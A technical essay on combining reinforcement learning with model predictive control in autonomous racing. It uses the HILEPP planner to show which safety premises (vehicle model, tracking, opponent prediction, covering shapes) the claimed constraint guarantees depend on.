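# Safety guarantees of reinforcement learning wrapped in model predictive control: what depends on the vehicle model and what on predicted opponents

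## A learned policy inside a planner with constraints

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way to control machines that have to stay within limits. A computer predicts the machine's next few seconds with a mathematical model, searches for the best plan that respects the limits, carries out the first part of that plan and then plans again. Engineers use it in process plants, energy systems, robots and automated cars. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of the two methods as nearly complementary. MPC handles constraints well but needs a model simple enough to optimise over, while RL can learn from almost any simulator but struggles with safety.

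Many researchers have combined RL with MPC, and one common design places a neural network trained by RL inside an MPC planner. The network supplies the tactics and the planner enforces the constraints. This design suits racing because the cars run close to the limit of tyre grip, and tactics for overtaking and blocking are hard to write as equations. Designers can prove that the car in the planner's model satisfies the constraints if opponents drive as predicted, which is a narrower guarantee than the safety they often claim. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a planner needs to know how far that guarantee holds on a real track.

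### Why a trained network alone carries no guarantee

In RL, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state of the world. After every action the simulator returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less. When the policy is a neural network, $\theta$ stands for its many thousands of weights. Actor-critic methods, a popular family, train two networks side by side. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the actor, which is the policy itself, shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

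This procedure does not rule out crashes. The objective is an average, so a policy that leaves the track once in ten thousand runs can still score higher than a more careful one if it gains enough in the others. A penalty for crashing only discourages crashes, and the critic has trouble learning its effect because large but rare losses are particularly hard to estimate, according to the survey by Reiter and colleagues. The designer also has little basis for predicting what the policy will do in situations it did not meet in training, though its behaviour there may be sensible.

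Researchers have built safety into RL more directly, for example by giving the policy a budget of permitted violations. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, observed that most such methods provide weaker properties than a safety engineer wants, such as constraints that hold only on average. These methods also tie the safety argument to one policy and often to one task, so a new task needs a new argument. MPC instead puts the constraints in a calculation that runs while the car drives.

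### The MPC loop and the problem it solves

For a car, one pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Sensors and an estimator determine the current state: position, heading, speed and steering angle.
2. A vehicle model predicts how the state would develop under any candidate sequence of steering and pedal commands.
3. A numerical solver searches for the sequence with the lowest cost among those whose predicted states break no constraint.
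4. The car carries out the first command and discards the rest.
5. A moment later the loop starts again from a fresh measurement.

The last step gives MPC much of its practical strength because the controller follows a plan based on a slightly wrong prediction only briefly before correcting it with the next measurement. The horizon is the stretch of future that one plan covers.

In mathematical form, the solver faces this problem at every pass:

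$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{X,\,U}\quad & L(X,U)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=\hat{x},\\
& x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i), && i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_i\in\mathcal{X},\quad u_i\in\mathcal{U}, && i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_N\in\mathcal{S}^{t}.
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_i$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead, and $u_i$ is the control the car would apply at that step. $X$ collects the states from $x_0$ to $x_N$, $U$ collects the controls from $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$, and $N$ is the number of steps in the horizon. The cost $L$ scores a whole plan, with lower values for better plans. The plan starts from the measured state $\hat{x}$. The vehicle model $F$ takes a state and a control and returns the state one step later. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted states, which for a racing car means on the track, below top speed and clear of other cars. $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of controls the actuators can deliver. The last line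 requires the plan to end in a terminal set $\mathcal{S}^{t}$, because a plan that only had to be safe for five seconds could end at full speed in front of a wall.

A problem is feasible if at least one trajectory meets all these conditions. When the solver returns such a trajectory, every $x_i$ in it satisfies the constraints by definition. But the $x_i$ are outputs of the model $F$. If the tyres are colder than $F$ assumes, the real car will be in a different state at step $i$, and the solver's result doesn't guarantee that this state satisfies the constraints.

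### Two ways to put the policy inside

A safety filter is a module that passes a proposed action if a safe continuation exists, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive version uses the MPC problem above with a very plain cost. If $a$ is the action that the learned policy proposes, the filter solves

$$\min_{X,\,U}\ \|u_0-a\|^2$$

under the same constraints and applies $u_0$. When some safe plan begins with $a$, the minimum is zero and the action goes through untouched. When none does, the car receives the closest control that does begin a safe plan.

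Each solution therefore contains a backup plan as well as a control. If the solver finds a plan at one step but not a full-length one at the next, the old plan minus its first move still leads into the terminal set, so the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. If the failures continue, it keeps shortening the horizon. When the old plan runs out, the filter switches to a simple controller already known to be safe inside the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger compare the arrangement to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. The filter only has to keep the car within its limits, and any RL algorithm can take the student's role.

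The proof for the basic version assumes that the model matches the real system exactly within some region of states and controls, and that every plan stays inside that region. No real car meets this assumption. The full method, which was tried on a simulated pendulum, uses a model estimated from data, plans with stricter limits than the real ones, and aims to satisfy the constraints at all times with at least a chosen probability. Three years later, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail, and they proposed a recovery mechanism for when this happens.

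Predictive filters also typically need a measurement of the full state, as *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) notes, but a real car has to estimate part of its state, such as its sideways slip, from other readings. The field has not settled on one design since then. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) presents a learned filter for human-driven vehicles at the limits of handling, and still lists efficient prediction at scale as an open challenge.

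The other wrap lets the policy influence the planner's goals. The solver minimises a cost $L(X,U,a)$ that takes the policy's action $a$ as a parameter, but the action does not change the constraints. The action can be a target speed, a preferred side of the track, or a weight on either of these, and does not have to be a steering or pedal command. Reiter and colleagues call this a hierarchical architecture in their survey. The network runs before the solver and its output stays fixed during the optimisation, so even a very complicated network does not make the optimisation harder.

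The two wraps usually differ in training as well. Designers tend to add a filter after training the policy, so the policy has not learned to account for the filter's corrections, and the pair may perform worse than it could. When the policy sets the planner's cost, the planner can run during training as if it were part of the simulator, and the policy then learns which goals lead to good results when the planner acts on them.

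### HILEPP, the running example

HILEPP (Hierarchical Learning-based Predictive Planner) is a planner of this hierarchical kind for racing cars. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues at the University of Freiburg presented it in *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing* (2022) and tested it only in simulation. The 2025 survey lists two later studies, both published in 2024 by Zarrouki and colleagues, in which RL set the parameters of an MPC controller in real-world experiments with a race car. HILEPP is still useful to examine in detail because the paper gives the whole optimisation problem and nearly all the numbers in it.

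The system has three layers. At the top, the learned policy receives the curvature of the road at several points ahead, the lateral position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle (the car under control), and the relative position, speed and heading of each opponent. It returns a reference lateral position $n_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a reference speed $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A second variant, HILEPP-II, also returns two weights that set how strongly the planner's cost function penalises departures from those references. In the middle, the MPC planner turns the references into a trajectory that respects the constraints. At the bottom, a tracking controller is meant to make the car follow that trajectory. Reiter and colleagues leave this controller out of their work and assume that it tracks every feasible trajectory perfectly. The planner therefore outputs a sequence of states for the tracking controller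 to follow, whereas a textbook MPC loop sends its first control directly to the car.

The planner describes position relative to the track. Its state is $x=(\zeta,n,\alpha,v,\delta)$: distance along the centre line, sideways distance from it, heading relative to it, speed, and steering angle. The controls are the driving or braking force $F_d$ and the steering rate $r$. The model is

$$
\dot\zeta=\frac{v\cos\alpha}{1-n\kappa},\quad
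\dot n=v\sin\alpha,\quad
\dot\alpha=\frac{v}{l}\tan\delta-\kappa\dot\zeta,\quad
\dot v=\frac{F_d-F_{\mathrm{res}}}{m},\quad
\dot\delta=r,
$$

where a dot means rate of change, $\kappa$ is the curvature of the centre line at $\zeta$, $l$ is the length of the car in the model, $m$ its mass and $F_{\mathrm{res}}$ the air and rolling resistance. A standard numerical integration over one time step turns these equations into the function $F$. They describe a car that goes exactly where its wheels point. Tyres do not appear in them, and grip enters only through a separate constraint that caps the sideways acceleration, $|v^2\tan(\delta)/l|$.

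The planner minimizes the weighted squared distances between the planned states and the references, summed over the horizon, plus a penalty on large control inputs. It also penalizes slack variables, which are the amounts by which the solver may exceed some of the limits. Setting the reference speed above the car's top speed makes the planner approximately minimize travel time.

Suppose the policy outputs a target speed of 60 m/s in a long bend of 50 m radius. Sideways acceleration in a steady bend is speed squared divided by radius, so with a cap of 8 m/s² the planner can allow only about 20 m/s there, whatever the target. On an open straight, the planner would allow the same 60 m/s target.

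The simulated cars have these parameters:

| Quantity | Ego vehicle | Weaker opponents | Stronger opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,160 kg | 2,000 kg | 600 kg |
| Maximum driving force | 10 kN | 8 kN | 12 kN |
| Maximum braking force | 20 kN | 20 kN | 20 kN |
| Sideways acceleration limit | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 13 m/s² |
| Top speed | 60 m/s | 60 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Steering angle limit | 0.3 rad | 0.3 rad | 0.3 rad |
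| Steering rate limit | 0.39 rad/s | 0.39 rad/s | 0.39 rad/s |

The track extends 7 m to either side of the centre line. Each plan covers 50 steps of 0.1 s, a horizon of 5 s, or 300 m at top speed. On these figures, full braking decelerates the ego vehicle at about 17 m/s², more than twice the lateral acceleration the planner allows.

The training reward is the speed along the centre line divided by 200, plus one point for every opponent behind the ego vehicle. The speed term is only 0.3 at top speed, so overtaking one opponent is worth more than any increase in speed. The reward does not penalise collisions or leaving the track. The safety claim therefore depends entirely on the planner's constraints to prevent both.

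Reiter and colleagues write that they can guarantee safe behaviour "with respect to the chosen vehicle model and the prediction of the opponents". The version that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues presented under the same title at the European Control Conference in June 2023 reads "concerning the chosen vehicle model and the prediction of opponents", which means essentially the same. The two versions use identical vehicle and planner parameters, but the published one reports a million training steps instead of half a million, and somewhat different comparisons between the variants. In both abstracts, the claim mentions the vehicle model but not the opponents.

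Elsewhere, the paper also assumes perfect tracking. Its section on constraints adds the assumptions that the vehicle parameters are known and the measurements are free of noise. On that basis, the paper claims that the planner can guarantee "most limitations" in a straightforward way, and that the serious difficulty is the behaviour of opponents. The conclusion names the approach's major drawback as the restrictive prediction of opponents and the assumption that their driving policies never change.

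## Listing what each constraint depends on

The conditions on a safety guarantee are easily left out. The 2022 abstract of HILEPP qualifies its guarantee of safe and feasible trajectories with the words "related to the used model". When Reiter and colleagues presented the planner at a machine learning workshop in 2024, the corresponding sentence of the abstract lacked those words, so someone who read only that sentence could take the guarantee to be unconditional.

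Anyone building such a planner or judging a claim about one should therefore start by writing the guarantee as an implication: if all of these premises are true, the car stays within these limits. If a premise is false, the car may still get round the track safely, but the guarantee no longer gives a reason to expect it. If the car crashes even though the solver found a valid plan, at least one premise was false, and investigators can check each one.

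### Planned, driven and everyday safety

"The planner keeps the car safe" can mean three different things. Planned safety means that every state in the solver's trajectory meets the constraints. Driven safety means that the states the real car passes through meet them too. Everyday safety is what a spectator would mean: the car hits nothing, stays on the track and doesn't spin. Each needs more premises than the one before (∧ means "and"):

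$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{valid solution}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{planned safety}\\[4pt]
&\text{planned safety}\wedge\text{estimate}\wedge\text{model}\wedge\text{tracking}\\
&\quad\wedge\,\text{opponents}\wedge\text{sampling}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{driven safety}\\[4pt]
&\text{driven safety}\wedge\text{shapes}\wedge\text{limits}\wedge\text{completeness}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{everyday safety}
\end{aligned}
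$$

To check the first line, a computer only has to substitute the solver's solution into the constraints and confirm that the slack variables are zero. The remaining lines concern the world outside the computer.

One premise is that the plan starts from the car's true state. As Reiter and colleagues note in their survey, that state often has to come from an observer, a program that estimates it from a series of sensor readings. At a racing speed of 60 m/s, a one-degree error in the estimated heading shifts the predicted position one second ahead by about a metre.

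The model premise is that $F$ predicts the car's motion correctly, and the tracking premise is that the car follows the plan. The two are hard to separate in HILEPP, which assumes perfect tracking of every trajectory that is feasible according to the model. No controller could do that unless the real car can do everything the model allows, so the tracking premise also includes assumptions about tyre grip, brake response and any steering delay.

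The premise about opponents is that they will be where the planner expects them. A less visible premise concerns what happens between samples. A solver usually checks the constraints only at separate instants, which are 0.1 s apart in HILEPP, so the car could violate them in between. *Efficient Avoidance of Ellipsoidal Obstacles with Model Predictive Control for Mobile Robots* (2024) explicitly assumes that a safety margin and short enough intervals prevent this. Keeping the actual car safe over a whole race also requires a valid plan at every later step, which the terminal set is supposed to ensure.

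The last line of the implication is about whether the constraints describe the right things. The planner's shapes must cover the real cars, its numerical limits must match real physical limits, and its list of constraints must be complete. HILEPP has constraints for the vehicle's own limits, the track edges and other cars, but none for debris or a burst tyre.

Some premises hold only with a certain probability. If premise $i$ fails with probability at most $p_i$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $\sum_i p_i$, whether or not the failures are independent. If five premises each hold in 99% of races, the guarantee is therefore only certain to apply in 95% of races, so opponent predictions that hold in 99% of races aren't enough to give the car a 99% guarantee.

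A paper can state these assumptions briefly. *Frenet-Cartesian Model Representations for Automotive Obstacle Avoidance within Nonlinear MPC* (Reiter, Nurkanović and colleagues, 2022) tests ways of describing obstacles to a planner much like HILEPP's. Before the results, it states that the simulator uses the same vehicle model as the planner, that the planner knows the other vehicles' planned trajectories, and that those vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. These simplifications make the premises about the vehicle model and opponents true in the simulator. That is reasonable for comparing obstacle shapes, but the results are not evidence that either premise holds on a road.

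### HILEPP's constraints one by one

The table lists what must be true for the real car to obey each of HILEPP's constraints, assuming the solver has returned a valid solution.

| Constraint | State estimate | Vehicle model and tracking | Opponents' behaviour | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded driving and braking force | no | no | no | a tracking controller with the same limits |
| Commanded steering rate | no | no | no | a tracking controller with the same limits |
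| Steering angle | yes | yes | no | |
| Speed | yes | yes | no | |
| Sideways acceleration | yes | yes | no | a cap below the tyres' real grip |
| Heading relative to the track | yes | yes | no | a correct track map |
| Track edges | yes | yes | no | a correct track map and room for the car's width |
| Distance to opponents | yes | yes | yes | shapes that cover both cars |
| Heading and speed at the end of the plan | yes | yes | no | a correct track map |

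The solver sets the force and steering rate directly, so it can keep both within their limits. In a textbook MPC loop, these two limits hold by construction even if every prediction is wrong. In HILEPP, the tracking controller computes its own commands, so the limits apply to the real commands only if that controller also enforces them. Even then, the limits apply only to commands, and a command for 20 kN of braking produces less force if the road surface can't support it.

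All the other limits apply to predicted quantities, some of which are easier to predict than others. The steering angle is the accumulated steering rate, so it can be predicted well as long as the steering motor keeps up. Speed depends on the car's mass, the force that reaches the road and the resistance. In their obstacle paper, Reiter and colleagues include a constant, known wind, whereas HILEPP computes air resistance from the car's speed alone and so assumes still air. Errors in speed and heading add to the error in the predicted track position, as does any error in the map's curvature.

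The track-edge constraint also depends on where its 7 m limit lies relative to the real edge. It keeps the middle of the car's rear axle within 7 m of the centre line, but the simulated car is 1.9 m wide. If the real edge is at 7 m, a plan may put almost a metre of the car outside it, and more at the front when the car points outwards. With a heading of 0.1 rad on a straight, the outer front corner would be about 8.3 m from the centre line. If the 7 m limit already includes a margin inside the real edge, there may be no problem, but the claim should then include the size of that margin.

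The planner keeps sideways acceleration, computed as $v^2\tan(\delta)/l$, below 8 m/s². This looks like a limit on tyre grip, but the formula uses only the speed $v$, the steering angle $\delta$ and the wheelbase $l$, with no information about the tyres or the surface.

A car with a wheelbase of 3.4 m needs a steering angle of about 0.068 rad to take a bend of 50 m radius at 20 m/s, and the formula gives a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s². On a dry track the tyres may well provide that. If rain reduces the available grip to 5 m/s², the formula still gives 8 m/s² because the speed and steering angle are the same, so the plan still counts as valid. But the car can only manage a curve of 80 m radius, and after one second it is about 1.5 m wide of the plan.

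The cap therefore stands in for the grip limit, and works only if the real limit is always higher. In the obstacle paper, the ego vehicle has the same mass, wheelbase and body size as in HILEPP but a cap of 5 m/s², so the cap is evidently a setting rather than a property of the car. Tyres also share their grip between braking and cornering, but HILEPP limits the two separately, so a plan can combine maximum braking with maximum cornering.

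The constraint on distance to opponents depends on everything listed so far and on the other cars' current positions, future positions, future headings and sizes. HILEPP predicts their motion with a fixed rule, and errors in those predictions directly affect this constraint.

### Covering the cars with simple shapes

HILEPP approximates the roughly rectangular cars with a circle for the ego vehicle and an ellipse for each opponent, because the solver can handle the distance between these shapes quickly. In the obstacle paper, Reiter and colleagues compared different shapes over 500 simulated runs per scenario. For car-sized obstacles, their preferred formulation took 1.4 ms per planning step with an ellipse, 3.6 ms with three circles and 7.7 ms with a line that separates the two rectangles. The separating line adds no empty space around the cars and should in theory be the most accurate.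 To the researchers' surprise, it also led to less progress along the road, probably because the solver's linear approximations represented the shapes poorly.

They also found a reason to check distances in ordinary map coordinates, as HILEPP does. In coordinates that follow the road, a convex shape can become non-convex in a bend, and the solver's linear approximations then no longer safely contain it. A planner that checks distances in road coordinates therefore needs the extra premise that these approximations still contain the shape.

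The cover works only if the ellipse contains the whole opponent, the circle contains the whole ego vehicle, and the planner's formula keeps the circle and ellipse apart. To simplify the calculation, the planner shrinks the ego vehicle to a point and enlarges the ellipse to compensate. The exact enlarged region is the Minkowski sum of the two shapes, which contains every offset between their centres at which they touch or overlap. The formula is difficult to get right because this region is generally not an ellipse, so designers approximate it. If the approximation leaves out any part of the exact region, it permits a collision, and any extra area it includes excludes safe positions.

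The obstacle paper uses an approximation that adds the circle's radius to both semi-axes of the ellipse. Brito, Floor and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Collision Avoidance in Unstructured Dynamic Environments*, had already pointed out that this is incorrect and that collisions can still occur, because the enlarged ellipse is slightly too small along the diagonals. They compute how much more to add so that the ellipse contains the whole collision region.

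HILEPP's printed formula is different. If the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ holds the squared semi-axes of the opponent's ellipse, the enlarged ellipse has the matrix

$$\Sigma=\hat\Sigma+(r_{\mathrm{ego}}+\Delta r)^2\,\mathbb{I},$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ego}}$ is the radius of the ego vehicle's circle, $\Delta r$ a safety distance and $\mathbb{I}$ the identity matrix. A semi-axis $a$ becomes $\sqrt{a^2+(r_{\mathrm{ego}}+\Delta r)^2}$, which is less than $a+r_{\mathrm{ego}}$ unless $\Delta r$ is large. Gao, Messerer and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time-Feasible Collision-Free Motion Planning For Ellipsoidal Objects*, give a rule that does cover the region. For two ellipses with matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, it uses

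$$\frac{M_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{M_2}{\beta_2},\qquad \beta_1,\beta_2>0,\quad \beta_1+\beta_2=1.$$

With $\Delta r=0$, HILEPP's formula amounts to setting both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 1, which this rule forbids.

The size of the shortfall follows from the dimensions of the simulated cars, which are 4 m long and 1.9 m wide. A circle of radius 2.21 m covers the ego vehicle. In the obstacle paper, the ellipse's semi-axes are the length and width divided by $\sqrt2$, which gives 2.83 m and 1.34 m for these cars. The table compares the resulting distances between the centres of two parallel cars.

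| Smallest distance between centres | Nose to tail | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Real bodies touch | 4.00 m | 1.90 m |
| Circle and ellipse touch | 5.04 m | 3.56 m |
| HILEPP's printed formula, $\Delta r=0$ | 3.59 m | 2.59 m |
| Radius added to both semi-axes | 5.04 m | 3.56 m |
| Correction by Brito and colleagues | 5.11 m | 3.63 m |
| Rule by Gao and colleagues, set to be exact nose to tail | 5.04 m | 3.79 m |

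Without a safety distance $\Delta r$, the printed formula would accept a plan in which one car overlaps the back of another by 41 cm. Preventing this would require a $\Delta r$ of at least 0.61 m, and keeping the circle and ellipse apart in every position would require about 1.96 m. The HILEPP paper gives no value for $\Delta r$, so readers cannot confirm from the paper that the shapes premise holds. The program used in the experiments may have had a large $\Delta r$ or a different formula, and Reiter and colleagues report no safety violations by HILEPP in simulation. Simply adding the radius introduces a much smaller error, at most about 7 cm for these cars.

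Covering shapes also make the planner leave more room than the cars need. Two of these cars side by side touch when their centres are 1.90 m apart, but a correct cover requires at least 3.56 m, so the planner will reject overtaking gaps that a human driver might take. *Efficient Collision-Avoidance Constraints for Ellipsoidal Obstacles in Optimal Control* (2025) notes that approximating the Minkowski sum from outside can be too conservative. Gao and colleagues reduce the excess separation by letting the solver choose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ along with the trajectory, so the constraint requires only that the ellipses don't overlap. They also tried fixing the two values using the previous plan, which was faster, lengthened the robot's route very little and still kept the ellipses apart. They ran this version on a real wheeled robot among virtual obstacles. Both versions still leave empty space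 between each ellipse and the rectangular car inside it.

### The claim about safe exploration

The HILEPP abstract also claims that the approach "restricts the exploration to safe trajectories". Exploration in RL means trying actions whose results the policy can't yet predict, and it is the main reason people hesitate to train a policy on a real car.

HILEPP was trained in a simulator that moves the car along the planner's trajectory. Tracking is perfect because there is no tracking controller that could introduce error, and the state is known exactly. In this simulator, the claim is nearly the same as planned safety, except that the opponents, which run the same planner with fixed settings, can deviate from the ego vehicle's predictions.

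The restriction still helped training. A policy that rarely crashes can use its training to learn tactics, and HILEPP quickly outperformed a policy that Reiter and colleagues trained by RL alone, which could not avoid crashes. But the training took place in a simulator, where crashes injure nobody, so the result doesn't show that exploration would be safe on a track.

Reiter and colleagues propose keeping the constrained planner in the loop during learning, which they write makes the approach suitable for safety-relevant environments. On a real car, that claim would require every premise of driven and everyday safety to hold during training, when those premises are hardest to satisfy. An untrained policy outputs odd targets, such as top speed along the edge of the track. The planner then produces plans at the limits of its constraints, where even a small error in the model or the estimate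 breaks one.

### A list of premises for other planners

The same list can be filled in for any planner of this type. Each entry should include its supporting evidence and a number where one exists. An entry without evidence is an assumption, and the sentence that states the guarantee should include it.

| Premise | What to write down | Entry for HILEPP |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | How the system confirms that the plan meets every constraint with zero slack | At a cost, the solver may exceed the limits on top speed, heading, track edges, steering angle, sideways acceleration and distance to opponents, but not those on force, steering rate and the end of the plan |
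| Estimate | Largest error in position, heading and speed, for the ego vehicle and for opponents | No measurement noise |
| Model | Largest prediction error, and the tyres, surface, load and weather it applies to | Known parameters, no tyre slip, still air |
| Tracking | Largest deviation from the plan, and the limits inside the tracking controller | Perfect tracking by a controller outside the paper |
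| Opponents | The region each opponent may occupy at each future time, and the reason to believe it | A fixed prediction rule and unchanging driving policies |
| Sampling | Time between checks, and how far the car travels in it | 0.1 s, or 6 m at top speed |
| Later steps | The reason why a valid plan will exist next time | Each plan ends with the car parallel to the track at no more than 15 m/s |
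| Shapes | Real dimensions, covering shapes, and a proof that the formula keeps them apart | Circle and ellipse, with no value for the safety distance |
| Limits | The physical boundary behind each number, and the margin to it | 8 m/s² stands for tyre grip, 7 m applies to the middle of the rear axle |
| Completeness | Hazards that no constraint covers | Debris and mechanical failure, among others |

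## Choosing what the learned policy may change

The list of premises does not include what the neural network has learned. HILEPP hardly needs such a premise, because its policy acts at a point in the planner where no output, however strange, can make a plan that breaks a hard limit count as valid. Other planners give the network more influence, so their guarantees also depend on the network.

| The policy sets | Racing example | Can its output change which plans count as valid? |
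|---|---|---|
| The cost | Target speed and lateral position | No, if the constraints are hard |
| A proposed control | A steering and pedal command that a safety filter checks | No, if the constraints are hard |
| A constraint parameter | The safety distance to opponents | Yes |
| The vehicle model | The mass or tyre grip in $F$ | Yes |

### Why a policy that only sets the cost cannot break a constraint

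Let $\mathcal{F}(\hat x)$ be the feasible set, which contains every plan $(X,U)$ that starts at the measured state $\hat x$, follows the vehicle model and meets all the constraints. When the policy outputs $a$, the solver returns

$$(X^*,U^*)\in\arg\min_{(X,U)\in\mathcal{F}(\hat x)}L(X,U,a).$$

The definition of $\mathcal{F}(\hat x)$ does not contain $a$, and a minimiser over a set always belongs to that set. So $(X^*,U^*)$ lies in $\mathcal{F}(\hat x)$ for every $a$, and therefore for all network weights. Training can change which valid plan the solver picks, but it cannot add a plan to the set. A safety filter is the special case with the cost $\|u_0-a\|^2$.

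The solver doesn't have to find the best plan, since any plan in $\mathcal{F}(\hat x)$ meets the constraints. But this argument covers only one planning problem at a time. The policy's targets influence where the car will be at the next step, and only a suitable terminal set ensures that a valid plan exists from there.

The constraints must also be hard, and many of HILEPP's are not, so the policy's targets compete with the penalties on the slack variables. Reiter and colleagues give the weights, which makes it possible to check who wins. Their planner penalises the squared speed error with a weight of 100 and the squared excess over top speed with a weight of 100 as well. If the policy outputs a target of 70 m/s and the limit is 60 m/s, these two terms for a single planned state add up to

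$$100\,(v-70)^2+100\,(v-60)^2,$$

which is smallest at 65 m/s. The other terms in the cost and the power of the engine will shift this number, but the speed limit clearly gives way to the policy's target.

The track edge is much firmer because its penalty also has a linear part. If the target lies 3 m outside the edge, a small move outwards from the edge lowers the tracking cost by 300 per metre but raises the slack penalty by at least 1,000,000 per metre, so the planned state stays inside. In HILEPP-II the policy sets the tracking weight itself. With the same target, it would need a weight of about 167,000, over 3,000 times the default, to push the plan off the track. A designer can rule this out by capping the weight and the target. A full proof would have to treat all the planned states together.

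### What HILEPP's experiments compared

HILEPP raced in three simulated scenarios, each a minute long. Three weaker cars start ahead of the ego vehicle in the overtaking scenario, and three stronger cars start behind it in the blocking scenario. In the mixed scenario, the ego vehicle starts between a stronger car and a weaker one. Each training episode has a new random road, with no bend tighter than a 25 m radius.

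Reiter and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards variety in the policy's actions. In the 2022 version of the paper, they trained for 500,000 steps per run, with 10 random seeds per scenario, and scored the final policies by total reward over 100 evaluation episodes. The comparison included the planner with fixed settings and no learned policy, and a policy trained by RL alone that issued the controls directly.

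Both variants of HILEPP achieved higher reward than the fixed planner or the policy without a planner. HILEPP-I, which sets only the two targets, learned faster, but HILEPP-II ended up with higher reward in the overtaking and mixed scenarios. The policy without a planner never matched even the fixed planner, despite an extensive search for good training settings. It struggled with the limit on sideways acceleration and learned to drive slowly and block the cars behind. Blocking is useless in the overtaking scenario, where every opponent starts ahead, and the policy's reward there was so low that Reiter and colleagues left it out of the final plot.

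The fixed planner and HILEPP have the same constraints, so the difference in reward between them is good evidence that the policy learned useful tactics. The comparison with RL alone is weaker evidence about safety. Because the reward doesn't penalise crashes, the policy without a planner had little reason to avoid them beyond any reward it lost afterwards. A policy trained with a crash penalty might have done better. Reiter and colleagues show the rewards only as plots and don't report the number of crashes.

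### A blocking policy with no collision constraint

The feasible-set argument applies only to the limits that the planner treats as constraints. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) trained an SAC policy to keep a faster car from overtaking. The policy places reference points on the track ahead, and the planner's cost function draws the trajectory towards them. The planning horizon is 3 s, and the planner's model includes tyre forces. Its constraints include the grip available at each axle.

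The policy was trained on 10,000 short segments of randomly generated track and tested in simulation on the Thunderhill West circuit, which was not part of its training. The opponent's tyres had more grip. The benchmark was the same planner without the reference points. It held off the opponent in four of the circuit's nine segments, so the comparison covers only the other five.

| Segment | Time until overtaken, planner alone | Time until overtaken, planner with policy |
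|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2 s | 15.4 s |
| 6 | 7.6 s | 20.0 s |
| 7 | 6.0 s | 13.8 s |
| 8 | 7.2 s | 17.6 s |
| 9 | 8.8 s | 6.3 s |
| Mean | 8.8 s | 14.6 s |

In segment 6, the opponent never got past during the 20 s that each simulation lasted. In segment 9, the policy made things worse, possibly because the corner leaves the opponent room whatever the ego vehicle does. Xi and colleagues give no times for the learned policy in the first four segments, so the mean doesn't show whether the policy would have lost a place that the benchmark kept.

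The policy sometimes placed its points side by side across the track, so no car could follow them. Because the points appear only in the cost function, the solver still returned a drivable plan, in which the car slowed down and moved sideways.

The constraints that Xi and colleagues describe cover only physical limits and the track edges, so the feasible set contains plans that run into the opponent. The planner's settings include a collision penalty with a weight of 1,500, but the solver avoids these plans only while that penalty outweighs what the car would gain from them, including getting closer to the policy's reference points. In training, the reward also includes a penalty if the cars come too close, and the episode ends.

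Whether the cars collide thus depends on what the policy has learned and how the weights balance. Training rewards the policy for staying ahead of a faster car. Xi and colleagues recorded collisions but report no collision rate. A guarantee like HILEPP's would require a constraint on the distance to the opponent, which might shorten the blocking times.

### Letting the policy change a constraint or the model

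If HILEPP's policy could also choose the safety distance $\Delta r$, training would favour a smaller distance whenever that let the car overtake, because the reward favours overtaking. For the simulated cars, the printed formula allows the bodies to overlap once $\Delta r$ falls below 0.61 m. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}_a(\hat x)$ would depend on the policy's output, so a plan could belong to it and still violate the designer's limits.

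If $\mathcal{F}_0(\hat x)$ is the feasible set under the designer's limits, the guarantee returns when every output the policy is allowed to produce satisfies

$$\varnothing\neq\mathcal{F}_a(\hat x)\subseteq\mathcal{F}_0(\hat x).$$

The inclusion condition means that the policy may tighten constraints but never loosen them. A fixed minimum for $\Delta r$ and a fixed maximum for the permitted sideways acceleration ensure this. The other condition is that at least one plan must satisfy the constraints. Fixed bounds can't ensure that, because whether such a plan exists depends on the state. For example, a safety distance of 3 m may be fine on an empty straight but impossible to keep with a car alongside. One remedy is to solve the problem again with the designer's limits whenever the policy's choice leaves no plan.

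*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier designs handled policy choices that leave the controller without a plan. Some penalise the policy for such choices during training, or relax the constraints and solve again. In another, the policy tunes a barrier constraint, which limits how quickly a vehicle may approach an obstacle, and the policy's outputs are unbounded.

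A policy that changes the vehicle model can do more damage, because the solver then applies the correct limits to a trajectory the real car won't follow. With HILEPP's mass of 1,160 kg and braking force of 20 kN, the ego vehicle needs about 104 m to stop from 60 m/s, ignoring air and rolling resistance. If the policy set the model's mass to 600 kg, the predicted distance would be 54 m. The solver could then return a plan in which the car stops 20 m short of an obstacle, when the real car would hit it at high speed.

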